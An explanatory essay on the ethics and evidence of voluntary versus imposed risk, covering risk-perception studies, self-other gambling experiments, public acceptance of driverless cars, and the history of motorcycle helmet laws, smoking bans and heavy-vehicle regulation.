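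The 2013 data are weak evidence that choice matters by itself. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine characteristics into one regression, each point towards "involuntary" added 10.2 points to a hazard's risk score. But each point towards "controllable" added 14.7, which is odd, since people usually find controllable hazards less worrying. Involuntary hazards also tend to be uncontrollable. A hazard that was one point more involuntary was typically about 0.72 points less controllable, which would take 10.6 points off its score and almost exactly cancel the 10.2. This agrees with the 1978 study, where voluntariness and perceived risk had a correlation of only 0.08. Large opposing effects like these are common when a regression has to separate nine overlapping ratings using 30 hazards.

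A more basic problem with all of these regressions is that they hold constant things that may depend on choice. Suppose people think a factory's fumes are unfair because the neighbours never agreed to them. Holding fairness constant would then remove part of the effect of choice and make it seem that choice doesn't matter. The regressions also predict how risky or dreadful a hazard seems, whereas Starr's claim was about what people will accept. A person may think motorcycling and a reactor are equally dangerous and still object only to the reactor.

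The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that the category of involuntary risk is much use to governments. In *Bad Deaths* (1997), he accepts that people will pay extra to avoid deaths that are dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. But he argues that some of these preferences come from confusion and selective attention, and don't justify all the regulation they lead to. Few risks are wholly involuntary, and he thinks it is more useful to ask how much it would cost to avoid a risk.

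The questionnaires give some support to this. In 2013 people rated surgery almost exactly midway between voluntary and involuntary, although patients normally sign a consent form. The respondents presumably had in mind a patient who would suffer or die without the operation. They put skiing at the voluntary end, and a skier loses little by staying at home. Much of what people call voluntariness may therefore be how little someone would lose by refusing.

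But how much people would lose by avoiding a risk can't be all that matters. Suppose that giving up motorcycling would be as bad for a rider as losing $5,000, and that moving away from a factory would cost a resident $5,000. Most people would still think that only the resident has a complaint against someone else.

Sunstein can explain the difference between the fumes and the rider's danger. He thinks three kinds of death deserve special attention: those that impose large externalities, those that follow unusual pain and suffering, and those that are unfairly distributed. The fumes are an externality, while the rider's danger mostly isn't. But the fumes are an externality only because the residents had no part in the decision, so this explanation still depends on choice. Asking who made the decision and who bore the harm is more precise than asking whether a risk feels voluntary.

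Ratings of existing hazards probably can't settle the dispute, because the hazards people choose differ in many other ways from the ones imposed on them. To isolate the effect of choice, a study would have to keep the danger the same and change only who decides.

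## Experiments on choosing risk for oneself and for others

An experimenter can approximate the difference between accepted and imposed risk by offering people the same gamble twice, once with their own money or health at stake and once with someone else's. In the second case, the person who bears the risk didn't choose it.

### Gambling with someone else's money or health

Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that, on average, people took very slightly more risk for others than for themselves. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gives the size of this effect as 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation. If one person chose for herself and another chose for somebody else, the second would take the greater risk about 53 percent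 of the time.

In hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, Polman and Wu found that people were more cautious when choosing for others, with effects of −0.66 to −0.78, much larger than the average. With effects of that size, if one person chose for themselves and another chose for somebody else, the second would take the greater risk only about 30 percent of the time.

Two other reviews found different averages. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, across 49 studies and 7,576 people. Pavel Atanasov's review of 18 studies, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others. The effect size was 0.15 overall and 0.33 when people could lose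 something, but there was no effect when they could only gain.

The reviews probably disagree because they included different mixes of decisions. In the studies that Batteux and colleagues collected, people took more risk for others than for themselves in personal matters, such as whether to ask someone out, and less in medical ones. With money, they took more risk for others when choosing between potential gains, and less when choosing between potential losses. Of the 78 results, 54 were about money and only 15 about medicine, so a review with more medical studies would have found more caution. The medical results are the most relevant to dangerous products because they involve injury and death.

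People's choices also depend on who the other person is. *Gambling on others' health*, a survey conducted during COVID-19, reports that people were most cautious when choosing for someone they loved, but chose the safe option less often for a stranger than for themselves. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, an experiment with real recipients, cautious people took more risk for a stranger than they did for themselves and risk-seeking people took less, while choices for a friend matched people's choices for themselves. Most third parties endangered by a product are strangers to its maker and user.

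Being held accountable may also change people's decisions. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which people took more risk with other people's money than with their own, but this difference disappeared when the experimenters made them accountable for their choices.

Mayiwar looked for these effects among people who make decisions for others at work. His four experiments had 1,337 participants, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders in Norway, who considered pensions, redundancies and pay negotiations. He found almost no difference between their choices for themselves and their choices for a client or colleague. The experiments were large enough to detect effects of about 0.25 to 0.39 reliably, so they would almost certainly have found one of −0.66 but could easily have missed one of 0.10. The wording of the question had a larger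 effect than who would bear the risk, with participants taking more risk when the outcomes were described as losses instead of gains.

### When caution costs something

Most of these experiments let people choose for somebody else at no cost to themselves. A participant who doesn't care about the other person can then pick any option, and the researcher will mistake that choice for a preference. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) solved this problem in *I Choose For You* by making participants give up their own money.

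Their method is easiest to follow with an example:

1. A participant says she would be equally happy with $8 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $19.
2. The experimenters multiply both by 1.5 for another person, who could receive $12 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $28.50.
3. The participant says how much of her own money she would give up for the other person to have the $12, and how much for the other person to have the gamble.
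4. If she would give up $5 for the certain sum and only $4 for the gamble, she is more cautious for the other person than for herself.

A significant share of participants were selfish, meaning they would give up nothing for either. Among the 267 people in the analysis, the most common pattern was to be more cautious for others than for themselves. The usual questions, which required no sacrifice, underestimated how many people showed this pattern.

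The stakes were small, however. Participants earned about $9 on average, and only one in five had a chance of a bonus that depended on their choices. Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions, which is mildly reassuring, but the real decisions in this research usually involve only a few dollars. Experimenters cannot ethically let participants decide whether to expose strangers to a real chance of death.

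In these experiments, the other person receives the winnings as well as the losses, much as a child benefits from a car journey that a parent chose, whereas a factory owner keeps the profit and passes on the danger. Agranov and colleagues describe an experiment by Christine Exley that is closer to the factory owner's situation. People chose between money for themselves and money for a charity, and they were less willing to give when the charity might get nothing. Exley concluded that people use risk as an excuse for selfishness. A manufacturer faces a similar temptation when it has to pay for a safety feature that only might save a stranger.

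### Choosing a risk and controlling it

Questionnaires often treat choice and control as nearly the same thing, but a motorcycle passenger has choice without control. A conscript who drives an army lorry controls it but didn't choose to be there.

Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007), in *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception*, distinguished being able to influence a risk's outcome from having chosen the risk. In three studies of risks such as taking ecstasy and having unsafe sex, a risk seemed smaller when people could influence the outcome, but larger when they had chosen it. Nordgren and colleagues attribute the second result to regret, because people who choose a risk can imagine blaming themselves if it goes wrong, and that thought makes the risk seem worse.

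Both effects are the opposite of those in Fox-Glassman and Weber's regression. That regression used group averages, so Nordgren and colleagues' studies are probably the better guide to how one person judges one risk. But their explanation may not apply to every chosen risk. People easily imagine regretting unsafe sex the next morning, but may not think about regret when they get into a car.

If the finding is right, people tolerate the dangers they choose for some reason other than thinking them small. A motorcyclist may judge his risk accurately, or even overestimate it, and still believe he is entitled to take it.

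### Whom a driverless car should protect

Researchers have tested these questions most thoroughly on driverless cars, which endanger both the people inside them and strangers outside.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, used six online surveys in 2015 to ask Americans what an autonomous car should do if it could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. The scores in the table are out of 100.

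| People | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy a car that protects you and a relative at all costs, or one that would sacrifice you both to save more people? | Medians of 50 and 19 |
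| 267 | How many points does a car that kills its passenger to save ten people deserve for morality, for others to have and for you to buy? | Medians of 50, 50 and 33 |
| 376 | Should the law require such a sacrifice from the car's software, to save ten people? | Average between 33 and 46 |
| 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car without such a law, and with one? | Medians of 59 and 21 |

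People admired cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted others to have them, but were less keen to buy one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone is safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is safer in a car that protects her first. Governments often solve such dilemmas through regulation, but respondents also disliked the idea of making it compulsory for cars to minimise deaths.

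A compulsory rule could even increase road deaths. Suppose driverless cars would eventually prevent 20,000 road deaths a year, and a rule that made them sacrifice passengers to save pedestrians would prevent another 100. If the rule deterred enough buyers to delay the cars' benefits by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for the lives lost. These numbers are illustrative, but collisions that force a choice between passenger and pedestrian are surely much rarer than ordinary crashes.

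The surveys also happen to test whether accepted risk matters. Fewer than a quarter of people favoured sacrificing one passenger to save one pedestrian, although most would have done so if they thought passengers should bear the danger because they chose the ride. In the fourth survey, people also rated a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten as highly moral, just as they did a car that killed its own passenger to save ten. The number of lives seems to have mattered far more to them than who had accepted the risk.

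This isn't strong evidence against the distinction, because the researchers never asked about it directly. Respondents may have thought that pedestrians in the road were partly to blame, or that a car should swerve only if doing so saves lives overall. The scenarios also made death certain, whereas real drivers and engineers deal with small probabilities. Participants earned 25 cents and were imagining a product they couldn't buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that early opinions on a new public issue might not last.

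### How much safer than a human driver

Regulators also need to know how safe a driverless car must be before people will tolerate it. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China and concluded that it must be four to five times as safe as a human-driven car. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey in South Korea and found much the same.

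Nobody in these surveys had to name a multiple, which people are bad at. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider either human drivers or driverless cars. Everyone then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers worked out the level of risk that half of each group would accept and compared the two. These are the results in micromorts a year:

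| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from human drivers that half would accept | 10 | 2.1 |
| Risk from driverless cars that half would accept | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual risk of dying on the roads | 85 | 188 |

People were randomly assigned to answer about one kind of car, so the gap between the first two rows must come from the kind of car. Averaged over a range of acceptance rates, that gap was 5.5 to 1 in South Korea and 4.7 to 1 in China. People were somewhat less demanding about injuries, where the ratios were 4.0 to 1 in South Korea and 2.4 to 1 in China.

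The last row is a good reason not to treat the stated limits as predictions of behaviour. Half the South Koreans said they would accept only an eighth of the risk that human drivers already imposed on them, and half the Chinese only about a ninetieth. Yet presumably almost all of them still used roads, so the figure of 0.5 micromorts for driverless cars is weak evidence of what they would do. The ratio is more believable than the limits, since whatever made people answer too strictly probably affected both groups.

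### Trust, control and driving skill

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that losing control when a computer drives can't fully explain why people hold it to a stricter standard. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi with either a human driver or a self-driving system, described as exactly as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving system, even though a taxi passenger has no control in either case.

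The students who considered the self-driving taxi trusted it less, and their lower trust accounted for the difference. Fear and dread, which questionnaires about technology emphasise, did not explain it. But the researchers didn't vary trust themselves. They measured it in the same questionnaire, so a student who had already decided against the taxi might have reported low trust to match that decision.

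Overconfidence is another possible cause. In three preregistered studies with 4,566 people, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, traced people's extreme safety demands for self-driving cars to two biases, a general distrust of algorithms and most drivers' belief that they drive better than average. In an article for Inverse, Bonnefon explained that a self-driving car slightly safer than the average driver would make anyone who drives no better than average safer, but someone who believes she is much better than average will think it would make her less safe. If she thinks her chance of crashing is a fifth of the average, she will want a car more than five times as safe as the average driver.

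This belief may be partly correct, because a small number of very bad drivers can raise the average risk for everyone. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then have, on average, only 56 percent of the overall average risk, so most people could truthfully say that they are safer than average. It would be sensible for a typical driver in that group to want a car about 1.8 times as safe as the average driver before letting it drive, which is far less than four or five times.

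Overconfidence explains less about people who don't drive. Of the 292 students in the taxi experiment, 207 had no driving experience, so they could hardly have been comparing the taxi with their own skill. Overconfidence also can't explain the views of pedestrians, who are exposed to other people's driving however well they themselves drive. Shariff and colleagues found both biases hard to overcome, and suggested that advocates of driverless cars may have been wrong to emphasize safety so much.

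### After the cars arrived

Most participants in all of these studies had never seen the cars they were asked about. By July 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles, according to *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026). Slotkin cites Waymo's own comparison with human drivers on the same roads, in which its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, 93 percent fewer injuries to pedestrians and 84 percent fewer crashes with cyclists. He adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions.

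A fall of 94 percent makes the cars about 17 times as safe by that measure, far more than the four or five times that people asked for. The survey figure was for deaths, though, which are much harder to compare. At the American rate of 1.05 deaths per 100 million miles in passenger cars, ordinary cars would have about 2.3 occupant deaths in 220 million miles, and about one time in ten they would have none. A fleet would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without an occupant's death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was five times as safe. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, calculated before the cars were in service that proving their reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

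The fall in pedestrian injuries matters most for imposed risk, because pedestrians never agreed to share their streets with either driverless cars or human drivers. If Waymo's figures are right, they are much safer beside a driverless car than beside a human driver. A car that notices people early and brakes in time also protects both passenger and pedestrian, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues' dilemmas require choosing between them.

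*Driving Intelligence*, a book by a computer scientist and a management consultant, takes a harsher view. In a passage quoted on Schneier on Security, one of them says that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths, and that a drug company can't excuse them by arguing that people die of cancer anyway. This is a weak argument about numbers, because a drug trial compares deaths among patients who take the drug with deaths among those who don't. It is a much stronger argument about consent, because pedestrians near an experimental car, unlike patients in a trial, haven't agreed to take part. A company that tests cars on public roads therefore needs good evidence before it starts and can't rely on later results.

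Slotkin thinks the public applies a double standard, and his main example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Traffic lights went out across a third of the city. At some junctions, Waymo's cars sent its staff requests for confirmation faster than they could be answered, and cars stopped in the road. The incident made the local news, although nobody was hurt. Slotkin says that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that those deaths did not make the local news.

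He has a point about the attention, but the comparison is uneven. Those 115 deaths are for the whole United States, and a city the size of San Francisco would account for about a quarter of one death. During the power cut, many cars also failed in a way that human drivers don't, stopping at about the same time because they all depended on the same small group of people. A fleet with an excellent record on ordinary days can still fail all at once on an unusual one. Average crash rates don't capture that risk, so residents had a reason to worry about it.

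Slotkin reports that Waymo's strong safety data has not increased public trust or settled whether people accept driverless cars in the cities where it operates. If people accepted the cars once they were four or five times as safe, as they said in surveys, Waymo's results should have been enough. Slotkin's report fits Shariff and colleagues' doubts about selling the cars on safety better than it fits a fixed threshold. But it isn't a clean test of whether stated demands predict reactions, because the surveys took place in China and South Korea and many Americans may never have seen Waymo's figures.

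The purchase surveys have been tested even less against real behaviour. Bonnefon and colleagues asked about buying a car, whereas a Waymo passenger buys a single journey. She doesn't choose between a car that protects her and one that protects others, because the company has already chosen the software. Enough people have been willing to ride for the service to grow this large, but a minority of enthusiasts making many trips could account for its 220 million miles. A better test would be to ask a city's residents for their views before the service starts and then record which of them use it.

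Even that would measure only the passengers, because pedestrians and cyclists can't avoid the risk by declining a ride. They can only complain to the service's regulators. After the power cut, Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco city supervisor, called for a hearing.

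## How motorcycles, tobacco smoke and heavy vehicles came to be regulated

The aim of protecting people from risks that others impose on them explains American rules on smoking fairly well, but not those on motorcycles or heavy vehicles. Restrictions on smoking largely followed the discovery that it harms non-smokers. But nearly every state once made motorcyclists wear helmets, largely for their own good, and no federal rule limits the weight or hood height of a family's pickup, even though heavy vehicles kill people in lighter ones.

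### Helmet laws and federal money

After Congress passed the Highway Safety Act in 1966, the federal government made part of each state's highway money depend on safety measures, including a helmet law. According to *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States*, every state except California had a helmet law by 1975. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* reports 48 states, possibly because it counts only laws that applied to every rider.

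Many riders objected to the federal pressure on states as well as to the helmets. In 1969 *The Scene*, a column in the motorcycling magazine *Cycle World*, praised the states that resisted the "Federal Blackjack". The Senate voted in December 1975 to stop withholding federal money from states without helmet laws, and the change became law in 1976. By 1980 roughly half the states had repealed or weakened their helmet laws.

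Congress tried a milder financial penalty in 1991 and dropped it in 1995. Texas, Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Florida, Pennsylvania and Michigan then let most adults ride without helmets, though Louisiana reversed its decision in 2004. Missouri followed in 2020 and Nebraska in 2024. Today 17 states and the District of Columbia require all riders to wear helmets, 30 states require only some riders to wear them, usually the youngest, and Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire have no helmet law. California, the last state to hold out against a helmet law in the 1970s, has required helmets for all riders since 1992.

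Federal money explains why so many states changed their helmet laws between 1975 and 1980 much better than harm to others does, because motorcycle crashes harmed other people about as much in both years. Many legislators probably believed all along that helmets save lives but that riders should decide for themselves, and passed the laws only because their states would otherwise have lost federal road money.

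Britain acted without such pressure. *Paternalism in Historical Context* describes a 1956 bill that would have made helmets compulsory. Members of Parliament argued about whether "a man has a right to kill himself" by riding without one, and several speakers, including the transport secretary, doubted that compulsion was right. Six years later, about 30 percent of motorcyclists still rode without helmets, and more than 1,500 were dying each year. Britain made helmets compulsory in 1973 and has kept the rule ever since. The rule may have been easier to defend because British taxpayers cover nearly all of an injured rider's hospital bill. British riders also had no state legislatures to lobby.

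### Two courts on whose business a head injury is

American riders also challenged helmet laws in court. They won in the Michigan Court of Appeals' *American Motorcycle Ass'n v. Department of State Police* (1968), a case also known as *American Motorcycle Association v. Davids*. The riders quoted Mill's principle that people don't answer to society for conduct that concerns only themselves. The state's lawyers therefore looked for ways in which a bare head might endanger somebody else, and the judges rejected each one:

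| Argument for the law | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| A stone thrown up by another vehicle could hit a bareheaded rider, who might swerve into someone | Making manufacturers fit windshields would deal with stones, and the law's real aim was to prevent head injuries |
| The state needs healthy citizens who can support themselves | This "could lead to unlimited paternalism" |
| The state may regulate its highways | This would also justify making car drivers wear helmets or seat belts |

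The judges did not doubt that helmets work and called the law "admittedly wholesome", but they struck it down because it protected the rider only from himself. Their warning about seat belts proved accurate. New York began requiring them in 1984, and every state except New Hampshire now requires adult drivers to wear them.

Four years later a rider made the same argument in the federal district court in Massachusetts and lost. In *Simon v. Sargent* (1972), the judges assumed for the sake of argument that Mill's principle did limit what a government may do. They also agreed with the rider that the law's only realistic purpose was to prevent head injuries. But they denied that he alone would bear the consequences. After a crash, they wrote, "society picks the person up off the highway", takes him to a municipal hospital, may pay him unemployment compensation, and may have to support him and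 his family for life if he is permanently disabled. The US Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion.

In a footnote, the Massachusetts judges declined to rely on the state's interest in keeping its citizens productive, which some other courts had accepted. A taxpayer who pays for a rider's operation loses his own money, but if the rider stops working, other people lose only the benefit of his future work. Calling that a harm would imply that he owed them the work. A government that accepted the productivity argument could also object to early retirement.

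The two courts mostly agreed about the principle but disagreed about whether a hospital bill counts as harm to others. Most American courts have sided with Massachusetts, and Michigan's eventually did too. Michigan's Court of Appeals declined to follow its own earlier ruling in a case about a city ordinance with the same wording as the 1968 law. The Michigan Supreme Court then upheld the ordinance in *People v. Poucher* (1976), according to the Michigan Legislature's *Motorcycle Helmet Exception*. Since then, riders have won their victories in legislatures.

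### After the repeals in Florida and Michigan

Helmet laws get more riders to wear helmets. *Differences in outcomes of mandatory motorcycle helmet legislation by country income level* combines ten studies of 862,522 people, all of which found more helmet use after a law took effect. In rich countries, the odds of wearing a helmet rose about 53-fold. If half of riders wore helmets before a law, that increase would raise the share to about 98 percent.

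The number of deaths a repeal causes is harder to estimate. In July 2000, Florida began to let riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. Andreas Muller (2004), in *Florida's Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal and Fatality Rates*, estimated that deaths rose 48.6 percent in the following year. The rise was 38.2 percent after he adjusted for miles ridden, and 21.3 percent after he adjusted for the number of registered motorcycles.

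The gaps between these estimates show how much ridership matters. Dividing 1.486 by 1.213 implies that Florida had about 23 percent more registered motorcycles, but dividing 1.486 by 1.382 implies only about 8 percent more riding. Perhaps the new owners rode very little, or one of the measures is poor. Official motorcycle mileage figures are rough estimates, and Florida's registrations leave out tourists who ride in from other states.

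Better records wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it isn't obvious how much of the rise in deaths to attribute to the repeal. Some people may have taken up riding because they no longer needed a helmet. If they died, the repeal contributed to their deaths, but the number of deaths per motorcycle wouldn't show this. Others would have bought a motorcycle anyway, as many Americans did at the time in states that hadn't changed their laws, and it would be wrong to blame the repeal for all of their deaths.

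In *Florida's Weakened Motorcycle Helmet Law* (2006), Sergey Kyrychenko and Anne McCartt looked only at riders who crashed. About 31 of every 1,000 died in the two years before the repeal, and about 39 did in 2001 and 2002. They estimated that the old law would have prevented 117 deaths in the later period. This is probably the best of the Florida estimates, because the number of people riding has little effect on how often riders die in a crash. However, it leaves out anyone who took up motorcycling because of the repeal.

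In April 2012, Michigan repealed its helmet requirement for riders aged 21 or older who have passed a safety course or held a motorcycle endorsement for two years (Legal News, *Helmet law repeal worth another look*). Patrick Carter and colleagues (2017) compared crashes and hospital records from before and after the change. Helmet use among riders who crashed fell from 93.2 to 70.8 percent, yet the share who died stayed at about 3 percent, which seems at first to contradict Florida's experience. But among injured riders in hospital, the share with head injuries rose from 43.4 to 49.6 percent, and the share who needed brain surgery or similar treatment rose from 3.7 to 6.5 percent.

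The unchanged death rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Carter and colleagues found that riders without helmets had 1.84 times the odds of dying of riders with them, so the fall in helmet use should have raised deaths by about 18 percent. But Michigan had little more than a hundred motorcyclist deaths a year, and chance often moves a total that small by 10 percent or more, which could easily have hidden the rise. The increase in head injuries is more informative because many more riders are injured than killed.

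Deaths in a single state are limited evidence of a helmet law's effect. In Louisiana, motorcycle deaths rose after the state repealed its law in 1999, but the death rate did not return to its old level when the state restored the law in 2004. Something besides helmets must have made riding deadlier in the meantime, and the same may be true of other states that repealed their laws in those years.

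### Whether medical costs make the risk other people's business

The judges in Massachusetts were right that other people pay when an unhelmeted rider is hurt, which makes the injury partly an externality. Frederick Rivara and colleagues (1988) studied 105 motorcyclists whom a Seattle hospital treated for serious injuries, and found that public funds covered about 63 percent of the cost.

But someone who imposes a cost on others can often pay it. Suppose riding without a helmet for a year adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a brain injury that costs other people $500,000, for an expected cost of $500 a year. If the state charged riders $500 a year for a special licence plate that let them ride without a helmet, everyone else would break even on average, and riders who valued the freedom enough to pay could keep it. Medical costs are therefore a good reason to charge these riders, but a weaker reason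 to make them wear helmets.

Florida's insurance requirement is a weak version of this idea. Robert Ulmer and Veronika Northrup (2005), who evaluated the repeal for NHTSA, found that the required $10,000 would have covered the hospital costs of fewer than a quarter of riders admitted with head injuries. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because police can see whether a rider is wearing a helmet but not whether the rider is insured. Ambulance crews won't leave injured riders on the road because they lack insurance. The best cost-based argument for a helmet rule is therefore that society has promised to rescue everyone, and helmets are a cheap way to keep those rescues affordable.

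The same reasoning applies to skiing, drinking, overeating and anything else that sends people to hospital, so it has the defect the Michigan judges complained of. If the public could forbid any activity whose medical bills it shares, adults would have few risks left to accept.

Helmet laws don't follow the cost argument closely either. Pennsylvania's 2003 repeal kept the requirement for riders under 21 and for some older riders without enough experience or training (Cherry 2010, *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*), though a 20-year-old's brain injury costs a hospital about as much as a 22-year-old's. The exemptions make much more sense if legislators were applying Mill's conditions, that a person be mature and informed enough to choose. A helmet also doesn't protect the pedestrians whom motorcycles endanger. At $10 per micromort, the roughly 37 micromorts that a year's riding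 imposes on other people come to $370, not much less than the illustrative medical cost of $500.

Stacy Dickert-Conlin, Todd Elder and Brian Moore (2011) tested the external-cost argument in *Donorcycles* by measuring how helmet laws affect organ donations. Riders who die of head injuries are often young and healthy, and their other organs may be suitable for transplant. The economists compared donations in states that changed their helmet laws with donations elsewhere. When a state repealed its law, donations from people who died in motor vehicle accidents rose by about 10 percent.

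Two findings suggest that repealing helmet laws caused the increase in organ donations. Nearly all of the increase came from men, who account for more than 90 percent of motorcyclist deaths, and donations from people who died in other ways did not change. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues calculated that each death of a helmetless rider prevents or delays as many as 0.33 deaths among people waiting for a transplant.

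On those figures, 300 such deaths could save or prolong up to 100 lives. If the riders' lives count, far more is lost than gained. But someone who supports helmet laws only because of their effects on other people has to count the transplants and not the riders' deaths. If each of those 100 lives were worth $10 million, the organs would be worth $1 billion, or more than $3 million per rider killed, which would exceed most hospital bills. This is an upper limit, since many transplants delay a death rather than prevent it, and the calculation leaves out the effects on the riders' families. Still, hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to repeal helmet laws, so most supporters evidently care about the riders themselves, even when they talk about taxpayers.

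### Smoke that other people breathe

Governments learned that cigarettes harmed smokers long before they had good evidence that smoke harmed other people. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress required warning labels and later banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television, but adults could still smoke in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes.

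In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of 91,540 non-smoking wives whom he had followed for 14 years. He grouped them by how much their husbands smoked and compared their age-adjusted death rates from lung cancer. The rate was 1.61 times that of non-smokers' wives if the husband had given up or smoked fewer than 20 cigarettes a day, and 2.08 times if he smoked 20 or more. The risk rose with the amount the husband smoked, and his smoking made no clear difference to deaths from several other diseases. Both findings made it less likely that smokers' wives had more lung cancer simply because they led unhealthier lives.

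The evidence was not yet conclusive. Lawrence Garfinkel's study of more than 176,000 non-smoking American women, published the same year, found a much smaller increase in lung cancer risk, which could have been due to chance. Later reviews estimated that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent. If a non-smoker's lifetime chance of dying of lung cancer is about 1 percent, a 25 percent increase adds 2,500 micromorts, far less than the risk smokers take on themselves.

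In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded in a report, *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Smoking*, that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separating smokers from non-smokers within the same air space reduces exposure but does not eliminate it. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990. California banned smoking in most workplaces in 1995 and in bars in 1998. New York City and New York State followed in 2003. In 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including pubs.

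The order of events fits the idea that evidence of harm to others led to the bans, but some restrictions came too early for that evidence to explain them. Arizona limited smoking in certain public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broad law on indoor smoking in 1975, six years before Hirayama's paper. Non-smokers already disliked the smell and the stinging eyes, and some suspected more serious harm. Smoking was also becoming less common, so a ban inconvenienced fewer voters each year. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, 30 percent in the mid-1980s and 21 percent in the mid-2000s.

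The content of the laws is better evidence of the Surgeon General's influence than their dates are. Early laws mostly created no-smoking sections, which may satisfy a diner who merely dislikes smoke but aren't enough if smoke that drifts across the room causes cancer. Later laws increasingly banned indoor smoking altogether, as one would expect if the Surgeon General's conclusions had influenced legislators. In 1978 the Roper polling organisation warned the tobacco industry's lobby group that public concern about harm to non-smokers was the most serious threat the industry had yet faced.

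Japan is the best reason to doubt that evidence was enough to bring about smoking bans. Hirayama did his research there, but Japan had no national indoor ban with penalties until it passed a law in 2018, which took full effect in 2020 and exempted many small bars and restaurants. Lawmakers in Japan and the United States could read the same studies, but Japan's government owned about a third of the country's main tobacco company, and far more Japanese men than American men smoked in the 1980s. The evidence probably helped to cause the American bans, but only where smokers and tobacco companies were too weak to block them.

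Harm to others more clearly affected the kind of rule governments chose. By official estimates, smoking causes more than 480,000 deaths a year in the United States, only about 41,000 of them from second-hand smoke. Yet adults may still buy cigarettes and smoke them at home. Governments mostly use taxes, warnings and advertising limits to protect smokers, and reserve outright bans for places where other people have to breathe the smoke.

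### Heavy vehicles and the people they hit

By this standard, heavy vehicles should face tight restrictions. In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), the economist Michelle White estimated that for each million light trucks, such as SUVs and pickups, that replace cars in America, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die every year. A family that buys a light truck instead of a car therefore adds 34 to 93 micromorts a year to the combined risk of everyone else. The family itself becomes safer, but White found that for each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid, there are at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others.

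In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer separated the effect of weight from other differences by comparing people in vehicles of the same weight that had collided with heavier or lighter ones. When the other vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the risk of death was 40 to 50 percent higher. They estimated that the accident costs vehicles impose on others total $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents on each gallon of petrol. The federal petrol tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993.

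Some of this harm has since declined without a law requiring it. In 2003 carmakers voluntarily agreed to line up the fronts of SUVs and pickups better with those of cars. According to Samuel Monfort and Joseph Nolan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in 1989–92 SUVs were 132 percent more likely than cars to kill the driver of a car they hit, but by 2013–16 they were 28 percent more likely. Pickups were still about two and a half times as likely as cars to do so in the later period. White's estimates for SUVs are therefore probably too high for today's models, though greater weight still makes a vehicle more dangerous to the cars it hits.

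Better-aligned vehicle fronts do not protect pedestrians. Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that used federal crash records and vehicle measurements. A sedan's hood is usually less than 30 inches off the ground, so it strikes an adult below the waist and the person tends to roll onto it. A current pickup's hood averages nearly 45 inches, so it tends to hit people in the chest and push them onto the road, where the vehicle may run over them. The investigators linked the growth in hood height to between 200 and 400 extra pedestrian deaths a year.

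That is about 10 percent of the recent increase in pedestrian deaths, so most of the increase has other causes. The estimate is conservative because federal records leave out crashes in driveways and car parks, where drivers are especially likely to fail to see a small child.

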